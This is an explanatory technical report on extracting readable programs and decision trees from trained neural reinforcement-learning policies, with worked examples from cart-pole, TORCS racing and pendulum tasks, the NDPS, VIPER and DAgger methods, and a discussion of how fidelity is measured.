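# Extracting Programs from Neural Policies: Interpretability, Sample Efficiency, Safety and Prior Knowledge

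## What does it mean to write a neural policy as a program?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and repeats this many thousands of times. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes. When a neural network computes that rule, it is called a neural policy. Neural policies have done very well at Go, Atari games and controlling simulated robots, but a person who inspects one sees only a long list of numbers.

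Since 2018, several research groups have searched for short programs that behave much like a trained network. Such a program is called a programmatic policy, and people can read it, test it against a requirement, or change a line of it. The term also covers decision trees, which select an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation.

### A cart, a pole and two kinds of rule

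The usual small example is cart-pole, a problem that Barto, Sutton and Anderson described in 1983. A hinge joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track. The pole starts almost upright, and the agent has to keep it up by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. *Cart Pole*, a page in the documentation for the widely used Gymnasium library of test tasks, gives the details. At every step the agent reads the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or when it reaches the step limit. The limit is 200 steps in the older version and 500 in the newer one, so a perfect score in the older version would be poor in the newer one. The cart-pole scores from 2018 in this report are all out of 200.

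The formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of

- a set of states S (for cart-pole, every combination of the four readings);
- a set of actions A (push left, push right);
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

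"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a function π from S to A. Its return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. In cart-pole without discounting, the return is the number of steps the pole stays up.

A small neural policy for this task might have one hidden layer of 16 units. Each unit multiplies each of the four readings by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Two output units combine the 16 results into a score for "left" and a score for "right", and the policy pushes in the direction with the higher score. The policy has 114 adjustable numbers and uses 96 multiplications per decision. None of the 114 numbers stands for anything like "the pole is swinging to the right".

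Beside it stands a rule for the same task that Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, obtained by automatic search. In plain words it runs:

```
if (sum of recent cart positions) − (latest angular velocity of the pole) > 0
then push left
else push right
```

A reader can work out by hand what this rule will do, but it performs worse than the network that guided the search. On cart-pole, the better of the two versions of the search reached an average return of 183.15, against 197.53 for the network. The task counts as solved at 195.

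The difference in size grows for harder tasks. The same group's network for driving a simulated racing car had three layers of 600 units, with 720,000 weights between those layers alone. The program their search found for the accelerator uses two of the car's 29 sensors. It targets one engine speed when the car is very close to the track's centre line and a slightly lower one otherwise.

Every neural network is already a program in a trivial sense. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) "unfolded" small networks, linear rules and trees into plain Python, written as a sequence of arithmetic operations, to compare them on equal terms. Unfolding the 114-number network would give a correct program for cart-pole, but one about as hard to understand as the network itself. The goal of extraction is instead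 to find a different, shorter computation, in a language chosen for the purpose, whose actions come close to the network's. Because this program is separate from the network, what is true of it may not be true of the network.

### The search for a program

Program synthesis is the general name for this kind of search. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, in *Program Synthesis*, define it as the task of automatically finding a program that satisfies the user's intent, as expressed in some specification. For example, Excel can fill in a column from a few examples of the desired output by searching for a small program that fits them.

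For a neural policy, the specification comes from the network. The search treats the network as an oracle that returns the action it would take in any given state. Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh (2018), in *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis*, write the requirement as P(s) ≈ π(s), meaning that the program P should produce approximately the same action as the policy π in every state s, or at least in a sampled set of states. Cart-pole has infinitely many states, so in practice the program is only required to match the network on the sampled ones.

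The space of possible programs is enormous, and researchers cut it down in two ways. One is a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language that fixes which programs the search may consider. The DSL of Verma and colleagues contains numerical constants, basic operators, an instruction that looks up one reading from the recent past, and an instruction that runs through the last few readings and combines them, for example by adding them up. (This is why the cart-pole rule above can use past positions. Their policies see a history of observations, where the simplest textbook policy sees only the current state.)

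The other device is a sketch, a partial program or restricted grammar that a person supplies and the search fills in. For cart-pole, a sketch might be "if some combination of the four readings is above zero, push one way, otherwise the other", and the search would choose the combination and the directions. For the racing car, Verma and colleagues started from an engineer's knowledge that PID controllers drive well. A PID controller sets its output from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Their sketch allows any program that switches between PID controllers, and leaves the switching conditions and all the constants to the search. They consider the search typically impractical without some such prior on the program's shape.

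With these pieces one can state the problem exactly. Let E be the set of programs that the sketch permits, and R(e) the expected return of a program e. The goal is

e* = arg max R(e), over all e in E.

That is, find the permitted program with the highest return. Searching for it directly tends to go badly, because R jumps about irregularly as the program changes, and a search that moves by small edits gets little guidance from it. So Verma and colleagues bring in the network N and look instead for a program with a small distance

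d(e, N) = Σ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖, summed over all h in H,

where H is a chosen set of input histories. If the two cart-pole actions have the codes 0 and 1, this distance is simply the number of histories in H on which program and network push in different directions. It is an easier target than return because it scores each decision separately, whereas return adds up the consequences of a whole episode.

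The program that most closely imitates the oracle can earn far less reward than another program. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) prove this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* with a small constructed task, a corridor with a large reward down a side turning near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The oracle walks left and takes the turning. The policy "always go left" agrees with the oracle everywhere along its route except at the turning, so it misses the reward and collects nothing. "Always go right" collects nearly the full reward, but it disagrees with the oracle almost everywhere, so counting disagreements would favor "always go left". A designer therefore has to decide whether to imitate the oracle, maximize the return, or combine the two. Verma and colleagues use the distance from the oracle to choose the next candidate program and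 the return to decide whether to continue the search.

No network appears in the first formula. The network makes the search feasible, and other guides might work as well. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), a language model guides the search over programs while a numerical optimiser tunes their constants. *Code to Control* (2026) also builds its programs with a language model, and reports that they outperform PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural policies, on three Atari games even after PPO has trained for 20 million steps.

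### Three uses of an extracted program

Suppose the search has returned a short cart-pole rule. What it is good for depends on what happens to the network afterwards.

The network may continue to choose the actions, with the program serving only to explain it. Researchers call this post-hoc explanation and the program a surrogate model. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) names decision trees and their variants as the most common choice. A surrogate needs fidelity, meaning that its actions closely match the network's on a stated set of states. If it pushes left where the network pushes right, it misrepresents the network, however well it balances the pole. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, list unfaithfulness to the model's actual decision process among the known faults of explanation methods, and they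 argue for policies that are interpretable in themselves.

Verma (2019), in *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis*, describes source code that is "used in place of" the network. The network only helps produce the program, so fidelity to it stops mattering once the program runs on its own. The program's return and its provable properties matter instead. The literature classes such policies as intrinsically interpretable, and *TREX* (2026) gives decision trees and programmatic policies as examples. But the same search can produce a program to replace the network or one to explain it, and the two differ only in purpose. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that one can obtain an interpretable policy by imitating a trained one, and that other researchers extract a more understandable policy to explain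 the trained agent.

Whether a program should be editable depends on its purpose. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents tree programs that match their oracles and that people can change by hand. This is an advantage if the program replaces the network, but editing makes no sense if the program is meant to explain the network, because the edited program no longer describes it.

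A program can also be a step towards a better network. Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) proposed extracting a program, correcting it, training a new network to imitate the corrected version, and then continuing ordinary training. The program is temporary, and the method is judged by how good the next network is. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) presents a similar method that alternates between improving a policy in neural form and projecting it back onto the nearest program, but ends with a program.

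The cart-pole scores quoted earlier, 183 for the program and 198 for the network, mean something different under each use. If the program is meant to explain the network, the scores are almost no evidence that it does, because two policies can reach similar returns while disagreeing in many states. If it is meant to replace the network, it is about 14 points worse and falls short of the mark for solving the task, which may or may not be acceptable in exchange for a rule of three lines. If it is meant as a step towards a better network, one would have to train a network from the program to find out whether it helps.

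### Four aims

People extract programs from neural policies because they want a better policy. Bhupatiraju and colleagues list four ways a policy may improve: it may become safe, interpretable, sample efficient, or aligned with priors. They describe each only briefly, and their own experiment concentrates on sample efficiency, so the definitions here are somewhat fuller than theirs.

Safety means that the policy stays within stated limits even in the worst case. For example, a safe cart-pole policy never lets the pole tilt past 12 degrees, whichever permitted position it starts from.

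Interpretability means that a person can understand the policy's decisions. With an interpretable cart-pole policy, someone who knows the four readings can work out the next push before the cart moves. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure interpretability.

One method is more sample efficient than another if it needs less interaction with the environment to reach a given return. For example, a method that reaches an average return of 195 after a hundred training episodes is more sample efficient than one that needs ten thousand.

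Alignment with priors means the policy agrees with what people already know or want about how the task should be done. For example, anyone who has balanced a broom on their palm expects the cart to move towards the side where the pole is falling, and a policy aligned with that prior moves the cart that way.

These properties don't necessarily come together, though the word "interpretable" sometimes suggests that they do. The worst decision tree in Bhupatiraju and colleagues' experiment was as easy to inspect as any other, but it kept the pole up for only about nine of 200 steps. Reading the tree shows why it fails, which is useful, but doesn't make it balance the pole any better.

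A policy with a high return isn't necessarily safe either, and it can have one safety property but lack another. Bastani and colleagues extracted a cart-pole tree with a single question and two possible answers, for a version of the task in which the cart must also travel to the right. It scored a perfect 200. An automatic theorem prover then showed in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays within a set angle, although only for the first ten steps and under a simplified model of the physics. For the ordinary task they again obtained a tree with a perfect score, but neither it nor the network it came from was stable, in the sense that the pole and cart settle down to rest. A pole can sway for 200 steps without falling or settling, and it earns the same reward as one that settles. To get a stable tree, they had to extract it from a different oracle, a classical controller with its own stability guarantee.

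A policy can also be checkable and still be hard to read. The same group's tree for the Atari game Pong has 769 nodes. Their software took under three seconds per state to compute how far the input can shift before the tree's action changes, but I doubt many people would want to trace the tree by hand.

Sample efficiency is less closely related to extraction than the other goals are. Extracting a program from a fully trained network can make the policy more readable, but extraction alone saves no experience because the network has already used all the practice episodes it needed. When Bastani and colleagues plot the return of their cart-pole trees against the number of practice runs, they therefore include the runs that trained the oracle.

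The three-line cart-pole rule that Verma and colleagues found is readable but goes against prior expectations. It uses only where the cart has been and how fast the pole is turning, not the pole's angle, which is where most people would start if asked to write such a rule.

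## How is a program extracted from a trained network?

Verma and colleagues found the cart-pole rule with a method they named Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS). Their main test was TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator, where the policy sets the steering and accelerator at every time step. Like NDPS, many later methods record what the network does, fit a program to the record, run the program, and correct it where its behavior departs from the network's. They differ in which states they record, how much weight they give each state, and how they search for the program.

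### One run of the search

On a race track, NDPS goes through these steps:

1. **Train the oracle.** A standard algorithm for continuous actions, DDPG, trains a network to drive. The network stays fixed from then on.
2. **Record histories.** The network drives one lap, and the search stores the sensor readings at each step together with the network's action. These histories form the first version of the set H.
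3. **Choose a starting program.** The search builds a pool of programs that imitate the network closely on H, runs each in the simulator, and keeps the one with the highest return. The final result turns out to depend heavily on this choice.
4. **Add the states the program itself reaches.** The current program drives a lap. For every observation on that lap, the search asks the network which action it would have taken, and adds the pair to H. Verma and colleagues call this input augmentation.
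5. **Enumerate templates.** The search blanks out the constants in the current program, deletes some of its subexpressions, and regrows them by the rules of the sketch, shorter ones first. Each result is a template, a program with its structure settled and its numbers missing.
6. **Fit the constants.** For each template, a numerical optimiser looks for the constants that bring the program closest to the network on H.
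7. **Test the winner.** The closest program drives a lap. If its return is higher than the previous program's, the search goes back to step 4. If not, it stops and outputs the previous program.

"Closest" refers to the distance d(e, N) defined earlier. Actions in TORCS are real numbers, so if the network would set the accelerator to 0.80 for a given history and the program sets it to 0.65, that history adds 0.15 to the distance. The stopping rule is greedy, so the run ends after one round without a gain, even if a better program is two edits away.

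Step 6 uses Bayesian optimisation, which suits functions that are slow to evaluate and provide no gradient. It keeps a statistical estimate of the distance for constants it hasn't tried yet, tries a promising set, and updates the estimate. Verma and colleagues also tested a logical solver. For each history, they wrote a constraint that the program's output must match the network's within a fixed error, and the solver searched for constants that satisfied as many of these constraints as possible.

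The choice between the solver and Bayesian optimisation affects how well the program performs. The cart-pole score of 183 quoted earlier came from the solver, while Bayesian optimisation reached only 143. On mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the solver's program scored −108 and the Bayesian optimisation program scored −144. Only the solver's program passed the −110 threshold for solving the task. But the solver doesn't scale to continuous actions, so all the racing programs come from Bayesian optimisation.

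### Reading the accelerator program

Here is the accelerator program that NDPS found on Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks. The original writes the whole formula out twice, once for each branch. With the common part pulled out, it runs:

```
if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then target = 0.44
else target = 0.40

accelerator = 3.97 × (target − latest RPM)
            + 0.01 × (sum of target − RPM over the last five readings)
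            + 48.79 × (previous RPM − latest RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's position across the track, with zero at the centre line, and RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The last three lines are the terms of a PID controller.

Suppose the car is off the centre line and the engine speed has been steady at 0.30 for five readings. The first term is 3.97 × 0.10 = 0.397, the second adds 0.005, and the third is zero, so the program sets the accelerator to about 0.40. If the speed was instead steady at 0.29 and has just risen to 0.30, the first two terms barely change, but the third becomes 48.79 × (−0.01) = −0.488, and the total drops to about −0.09. The program then releases the accelerator although the engine is still well below its target speed. A reader can see from the constants that the third term usually dominates, since a rise of 0.01 between two readings cancels a shortfall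 of 0.12.

The branch has much less effect. It moves the target from 0.40 to 0.44, which raises the accelerator by about 0.16, but only inside a very thin band around the centre line. The steering program from the same run is a single PID controller that aims for the centre line, with no branch.

### What the parts of the method contribute

Verma and colleagues ran the search with one part removed at a time (an ablation). The table gives average lap times over a three-lap race, in minutes and seconds. "None" means the search found no program within twelve hours that could finish the race.

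| Policy | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Network (the oracle) | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS, no branches allowed | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without an oracle | 2:07.09 | none |
| NDPS without input augmentation | none | none |
| NDPS without a sketch | none | none |

Both policies were trained on CG-Speedway-1 and Aalborg, the harder track. The program is 13 per cent slower than the network on CG-Speedway-1 and 45 per cent slower on Aalborg. Its average reward per time step is 97 per cent of the network's on CG-Speedway-1 and 77 per cent on Aalborg. On unfamiliar tracks, the program did better than the network.

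The search still found a program for the easy track without the oracle, but its lap took twice as long. It found no program without a sketch. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the size of the unrestricted language, since a program drawn from it at random has almost no chance of finishing a lap. Branches made little difference, saving about six seconds on Aalborg and 0.04 seconds on CG-Speedway-1. NDPS is supposed to output the program with fewer branches when two programs lap within a second of each other, so one would expect a branch-free program for CG-Speedway-1, but the published one has a branch.

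The table doesn't show how much results vary across repeated searches, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from small differences. A timeout also shows only that twelve hours were not enough. Still, the failure without input augmentation occurred on both tracks, and there is a good theoretical reason to expect it.

### Why recorded laps are not enough

Without input augmentation, the search fits its program only to states from the network's own lap. This is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. The network drives well, so its lap contains few examples of a car about to hit a wall. If the program copies the network imperfectly, the car drifts a little to one side and reaches a position the program wasn't fitted to. The program's next action is then likely to be worse, and the car drifts further.

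Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let an episode last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π. Let π* be the oracle and ε the probability that the copy's action differs from the oracle's, measured on the states that the oracle visits. Then

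J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The square comes from the worst case. The copy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability about ε. After that mistake, it may fail to recover and incur the full cost at up to T further steps. With 200 steps per episode and one mistake per thousand steps, the bound allows 40 extra units of cost. If the episode is twice as long, it allows 160. Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that some tasks do incur this much extra cost.

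Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The oracle acts first, and the learner trains on the record. Then the learner acts, the oracle labels each state the learner reached with the action it would have taken there, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. After N rounds, the method returns the policy that does best in validation. Its bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1).

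Here ε_N is the average error of the best single policy the learner could have chosen, measured on the states the successive learners reached. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the oracle takes over immediately. When the oracle can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. With u = 5, an error rate of 0.001 and T = 200, the middle term is 1, compared with 40 before. When a single mistake ruins the episode, u is about as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning. The two error rates aren't quite comparable, because the learners' states are more varied than the oracle's and may be harder to fit.

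Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a person as the oracle and a simple linear controller as the learner. Extra demonstration laps did not help the behaviour-cloning version, because the laps were similar and contained no recoveries. The DAgger version stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the oracle was a planning algorithm that always jumped some distance before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because its data contained no examples of escaping. Early DAgger versions got stuck too, but the oracle labelled those positions, and later versions learned to escape.

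Verma and colleagues took input augmentation in NDPS from DAgger and applied it to programs. DAgger's theorem explains why the step helps, but its guarantee doesn't carry over, because it requires a learning algorithm with properties that a search over programs lacks.

### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts every disagreement with the oracle equally. In cart-pole, a wrong push hardly matters when the pole is upright and still, but it ends the episode when the pole is about to pass 12 degrees. A small tree can't match the oracle everywhere, so it should use its limited splits on the states where a mistake does the most harm. Bastani and colleagues built their method, VIPER, on this idea.

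It needs two quantities from the oracle. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the oracle from then on. V(s) is the reward to expect from following the oracle straight away, so V(s) = Q(s, π*(s)). The cost of the program's action in state s is the difference,

ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s)).

Each action the program takes can lower the return that the oracle could still earn from that point. The sum of these drops over the states the program visits in an episode equals, in expectation, the gap in return between the oracle and the program.

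Standard algorithms for fitting trees minimise classification mistakes, so VIPER turns the cost into a weight on each state. If the program agrees with the oracle in state s, the cost is zero. If it disagrees, the cost can't exceed the cost of the worst possible action. Therefore

ℓ(s, π) ≤ w(s) × [1 if π(s) ≠ π*(s), otherwise 0], where w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a) over all actions a.

VIPER collects states as DAgger does, resamples them with probability proportional to w(s), and fits an ordinary decision tree to the resampled states. After a set number of rounds, it returns the best tree.

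Suppose, in a made-up cart-pole example, that the data contain 990 calm states, where the right push leads to a return of 150 and the wrong one to 149, and 10 critical states, where the right push leads to 101 and the wrong one to 1, so the weights are 1 and 100. Critical states make up 1 per cent of the original data, but they have 10 × 100 = 1,000 of the total weight of 1,990, so they fill about half of the new sample. A tree that errs in 50 calm states makes more mistakes than a tree that errs in one critical state, but its weighted error is lower, at 50 against 100.

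On Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues compared the smallest trees that reached a given score with each method:

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

At a score of 20, the VIPER tree is 27 times smaller. Both methods need many more nodes to gain the last point, and a VIPER tree that scores 21 has six times as many nodes as one that scores 20.

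The weight w is exact only if there are two actions. With three actions worth 10, 9 and 0, the weight is 10, even if the program's mistake would be to take the second action and lose 1. This matters in the corridor task described earlier. Bastani and colleagues prove that the exact loss ℓ correctly ranks "always go right" above "always go left". The weight w does not, because in nearly every square the worst action is to turn where there is no turning, which ends the episode with nothing. Nearly every square therefore gets the same weight, and weighted counting makes the same wrong choice as plain counting. Their theoretical guarantee removes the factor u from DAgger's bound but moves the weights into the error term, so it is an improvement only if the program is accurate in the critical states. It also applies to an idealised version of the method that doesn't use trees.

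Many networks have no Q-function because their training adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. For these networks, Bastani and colleagues replace Q with the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to an action. If the network pushes left with probability 0.98 and right with probability 0.02, the gap between the two logarithms is 3.9. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the gap is 0.2. This method treats the network's confidence as a measure of how much the choice of action matters, which is reasonable for a well-trained network but not guaranteed to be accurate.

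Good weighting can't make up for a tree that is poorly suited to the task. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous joint forces, Bastani and colleagues' tree reached a return of 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes more generally that extracted trees perform poorly when a tree approximates the expert badly. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but still don't offer the best return for their size.

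### Building on the previous program

NDPS and VIPER have both become parts of larger methods. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act together. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two versions of PROPEL, the alternating method from the *Imitation-Projected* paper. One searches a domain-specific language, as NDPS does, and the other fits regression trees, as VIPER does. PROPEL repeatedly extracts a program from a changing network, so it would help if each search could start from the previous result.

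*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) describes a search that repeatedly picks a subexpression of the current program and tries every replacement the language allows, up to a fixed depth. Each function in the language has a type, so the search never tries to multiply a number by a true-or-false value. A replacement can contain the old subexpression, so an edit can turn b into b + 1, and programs can grow far beyond the depth of any single search. This saves a lot of computation. In one test, a single search to depth five evaluated about as many programs as twenty rounds at depth four.

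The search again runs inside a DAgger loop. It fits a first program to runs of the oracle, then runs that program, has the oracle label the states it reaches, and uses the labels to improve the program without starting over. The paper warns that, in all such methods, an oracle that isn't optimal may make mistakes in states it rarely sees, so its labels there do not always help.

The test task was a pendulum that starts anywhere and has to swing up and balance, with a limited torque at its base. The oracle was a network with two hidden layers of 24 units, trained for 5 million steps. After four rounds, the search had a program that could swing the pendulum up and balance it:

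```
torque = x1 × cos(exp(sign(x3 − 1 + (exp x2)²)))
```

The paper lists the inputs x1, x2 and x3 as the sine of the angle, its cosine, and the angular velocity. But the hand-written policy in the same paper makes sense only if x1 is the cosine and x2 the sine, and so does this program. Read that way, it is simpler than it looks. The sign function returns 1 or −1 (leaving aside an exact zero), and cos(exp(1)) is about −0.91, while cos(exp(−1)) is about 0.93. So the formula is an if-statement in disguise:

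```
if angular velocity + exp(2 × sin(angle)) − 1 > 0
then torque = −0.91 × cos(angle)
else torque = +0.93 × cos(angle)
```

Near the top, the cosine is close to 1 and the condition is roughly "velocity + 2 × angle > 0", so the program pushes against the pendulum's fall. Near the bottom, the cosine is close to −1, and the program pushes with the swing, which builds up energy. An engineer would recognise both strategies but wouldn't write them with the cosine of an exponential. The paper's list of what the language contains includes neither cosine nor the exponential.

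By round 56 the search had produced a program of 121 tokens. It resembled the network more closely than the short program did, but it earned only slightly more reward and was much harder to read. The short program already contained nearly everything useful in the network's policy. In a separate test the oracle was a hand-written program in the same language, so an exact copy was possible. After ten rounds the search had found a similar, effective policy, but not the original.

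### Extraction methods in 2026

Recent papers still often fit decision trees, and they obtain the labelled states in different ways. *ReShap* (2026) runs the trained network for a number of episodes and fits trees and regressions to every state it visited. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits one tree per agent to 100,000 recorded decisions. The trees have about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. As described, both papers use behaviour cloning, with no round in which the tree acts and the network corrects it. This is defensible if the tree only has to describe what the network does, because then only the states the network visits matter. If the tree will act by itself, the objection Ross and colleagues raised in 2010 still applies.

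A simple compromise is to add noise to the network's runs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) does this on an inverted pendulum, so that the record includes recoveries that undisturbed runs would never require. A decision tree of depth seven then keeps the pendulum up, helped by one hand-made input that measures how urgently the pole needs correcting. But a tree of this kind can only switch between fixed outputs, so the control signal jitters, which could cause severe wear on a physical machine.

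*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) changes the form of the program so that it can produce smooth outputs. Each final branch of its tree holds a linear formula for the action instead of a constant. Each question in the tree can also involve a weighted sum of readings, so one question is enough for a slanted boundary such as "angle + half the angular velocity > 0". An ordinary tree tests one reading at a time and has to approximate that boundary with a staircase of many small questions.

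Lopez-Miguel and colleagues combine several of the ideas above to choose states. They run the network, group the visited states into clusters so that common situations don't swamp rare ones, and sample new states by adding noise around the cluster centres. The network labels these samples, and the whole procedure runs inside a DAgger loop. Finally, they merge similar branches and drop inputs that contribute little. They report better fidelity, better returns and smaller models than earlier methods across nine control tasks. They describe VIPER as limited to networks with Q-values, which overlooks the substitute based on logarithms. However, VIPER's weight does require a minimum over all actions, which is awkward when actions are continuous.

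Other methods build a large decision tree and then shrink it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distils a network into a tree, then cuts branches using one of three strategies.

All these methods need a new search or fit for every network. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation of Neural A-life* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a trained transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer takes a set of observations with the corresponding actions and outputs a formula, token by token. The paper's agents move around a simulated grid and eat grass. Each agent has a network with 300 weights, which takes 11 inputs and selects one of five moves.

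No formulas exist for these networks, so Wang and colleagues generated random formulas of up to 30 tokens, ran each one on 1,024 random observations, and trained the transformer to recover the formula from the resulting actions. A typical short formula takes the largest of the five nearby grass levels, which amounts to the policy "go where there is most grass". The transformer never sees an evolved agent during training, but Wang and colleagues report that it copies evolved agents more accurately, on average, than a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds and mutates candidate formulas, and is much faster per agent. Speed matters in their work because the agents use the formulas to teach each other during their lifetimes. Accuracy here means agreement on a given set of observations, so it doesn't measure how well a copied agent performs once its own mistakes lead it to different observations.

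*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) also uses a transformer to write programs, but without a network to copy. Its test tasks come from Karel, a small teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The method treats writing a program as a game. Each move expands one unfinished part of the program using a grammar rule, and the only reward is the return the finished program earns when it runs. The transformer learned from 50,000 existing programs to predict the next move given the return still to be earned, and the method blocks any move that the grammar forbids.

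The paper compares the transformer with LEAPS, an earlier synthesis method, on six tasks. The transformer's best program scored higher on four, the same on one and lower on one. The transformer tried between 28 and 63 different programs per task, while LEAPS tried between 295 and 30,278. The paper calls this sample efficiency, but the count leaves out the 50,000 training programs. LEAPS scored higher, 0.80 against 0.66, on the task where it tried the most programs.

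The same paper learns chess strategies by a different method that is closer to extraction. A logic-based learner received 1,297 positions from beginners' online games, each with the move the player made, and searched for rules that reproduce those moves. When the chess engine Stockfish was used to measure the difference between moves, the rules imitated beginners better than random play did, but random play is a weak baseline. The beginners serve as the oracle, and the method would work the same way on moves from a neural chess player. But a method that learns only from a file of old games can't carry out DAgger's correction step, because it can't query the oracle about new positions.

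## Does the program explain the network or replace it?

A program can explain a network only if the two behave alike, and fidelity measures how alike they are. For a program P, a network N and a set D of test states, it is the share of states in which both choose the same action:

F(P, N, D) = (number of states s in D where P(s) = N(s)) ÷ (number of states in D).

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* uses this formula for trees fitted to the networks that steer a group of simulated drones. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines its fidelity score the same way. For continuous actions such as steering, a distance between the two outputs replaces the count.

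### Which states to test

A program's fidelity can vary widely with the states used to measure it. In the made-up cart-pole data from the discussion of VIPER, 990 states are calm and 10 are critical. A program that matches the network in every calm state but in no critical one has 99 per cent fidelity on the full set and 0 per cent on the critical states, and it drops the pole.

Researchers choose D in different ways. The drone study tests its trees on 20,000 held-out decisions by the networks and reports an average fidelity of 97.9 per cent. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests cart-pole trees on a grid with ten steps for each of the four readings. The grid has about 10,000 combinations, including some that a competent network hardly ever meets, such as a pole falling fast at the far end of the track. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) runs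 its trees for 5,000 episodes and compares each action with the one the original policy would have taken. Agreement ranges from 83 per cent for an agent with an exploring policy to 100 per cent for agents with a fixed one.

The right states for comparing the program with the network, like those used for fitting, depend on whether the network or the program will be in control. Comparing them on a grid of states treats both as mathematical functions and includes states that neither will ever reach.

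A high fidelity score can also be uninformative. *ReShap* recorded three networks playing the Atari game Ms Pac-Man, and one of them took the same action throughout. A program that always took that action would have perfect fidelity on those recordings, but a reader would learn nothing from it about what the network does in other situations. It therefore helps to know the score of a program that always chooses the network's most common action.

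A low score can come from a tree's limited inputs rather than from complexity in the network. The drone trees reached only 78.2 per cent when given the same 14 raw numbers as the networks, but 97.9 per cent after the researchers added hand-made quantities such as the distance to the nearest target. In *Understanding Your Agent*, part of the disagreement comes from the tree's lack of memory. The test environment deliberately contains situations in which two behaviours begin with the same action and then diverge, and the present state alone doesn't show which behaviour is under way.

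### What 98 per cent means over an episode

Suppose a program agrees with its network in 98 per cent of states, and suppose that each step is an independent draw. The chance that an episode of 200 steps passes without a single disagreement is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018,

or less than 2 per cent. The average episode contains four disagreements. For half of all episodes to pass without one, fidelity would have to be 99.65 per cent. At the drone study's 97.9 per cent, a single drone would get through a full 200-step episode without a disagreement 1.4 per cent of the time. With five drones, all five actions would match in only about 90 per cent of steps.

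In practice the steps aren't independent, because each state is much like the one before. A program that chooses a different action from the network when the pole leans slightly to the left will probably do so again at the next step, so disagreements come in clusters. If they come in runs of ten, an average episode contains 0.4 runs, and about two-thirds of episodes contain none (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67), compared with 2 per cent if the steps were independent.

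But if the program acts on its own, it can drift into unfamiliar states, where the 98 per cent figure no longer applies. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) fits its trees with DAgger for this reason. A per-step score therefore doesn't determine how many episodes go wrong, and the only way to find out is to run the program and count the failed episodes.

If the network keeps control, this drift does not occur, and the program simply describes the network's action incorrectly at each of the four disagreements per episode.

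### A program that drives more smoothly than its network

The racing programs of Verma and colleagues are a good test case because the same paper measures how both the program and the network behave. It mainly reports lap times and rewards, and gives no rate of agreement between the two. It also compares how much the steering varies over a race, and how far each car gets when the sensors for engine speed and track position, on which the programs depend, fail half the time.

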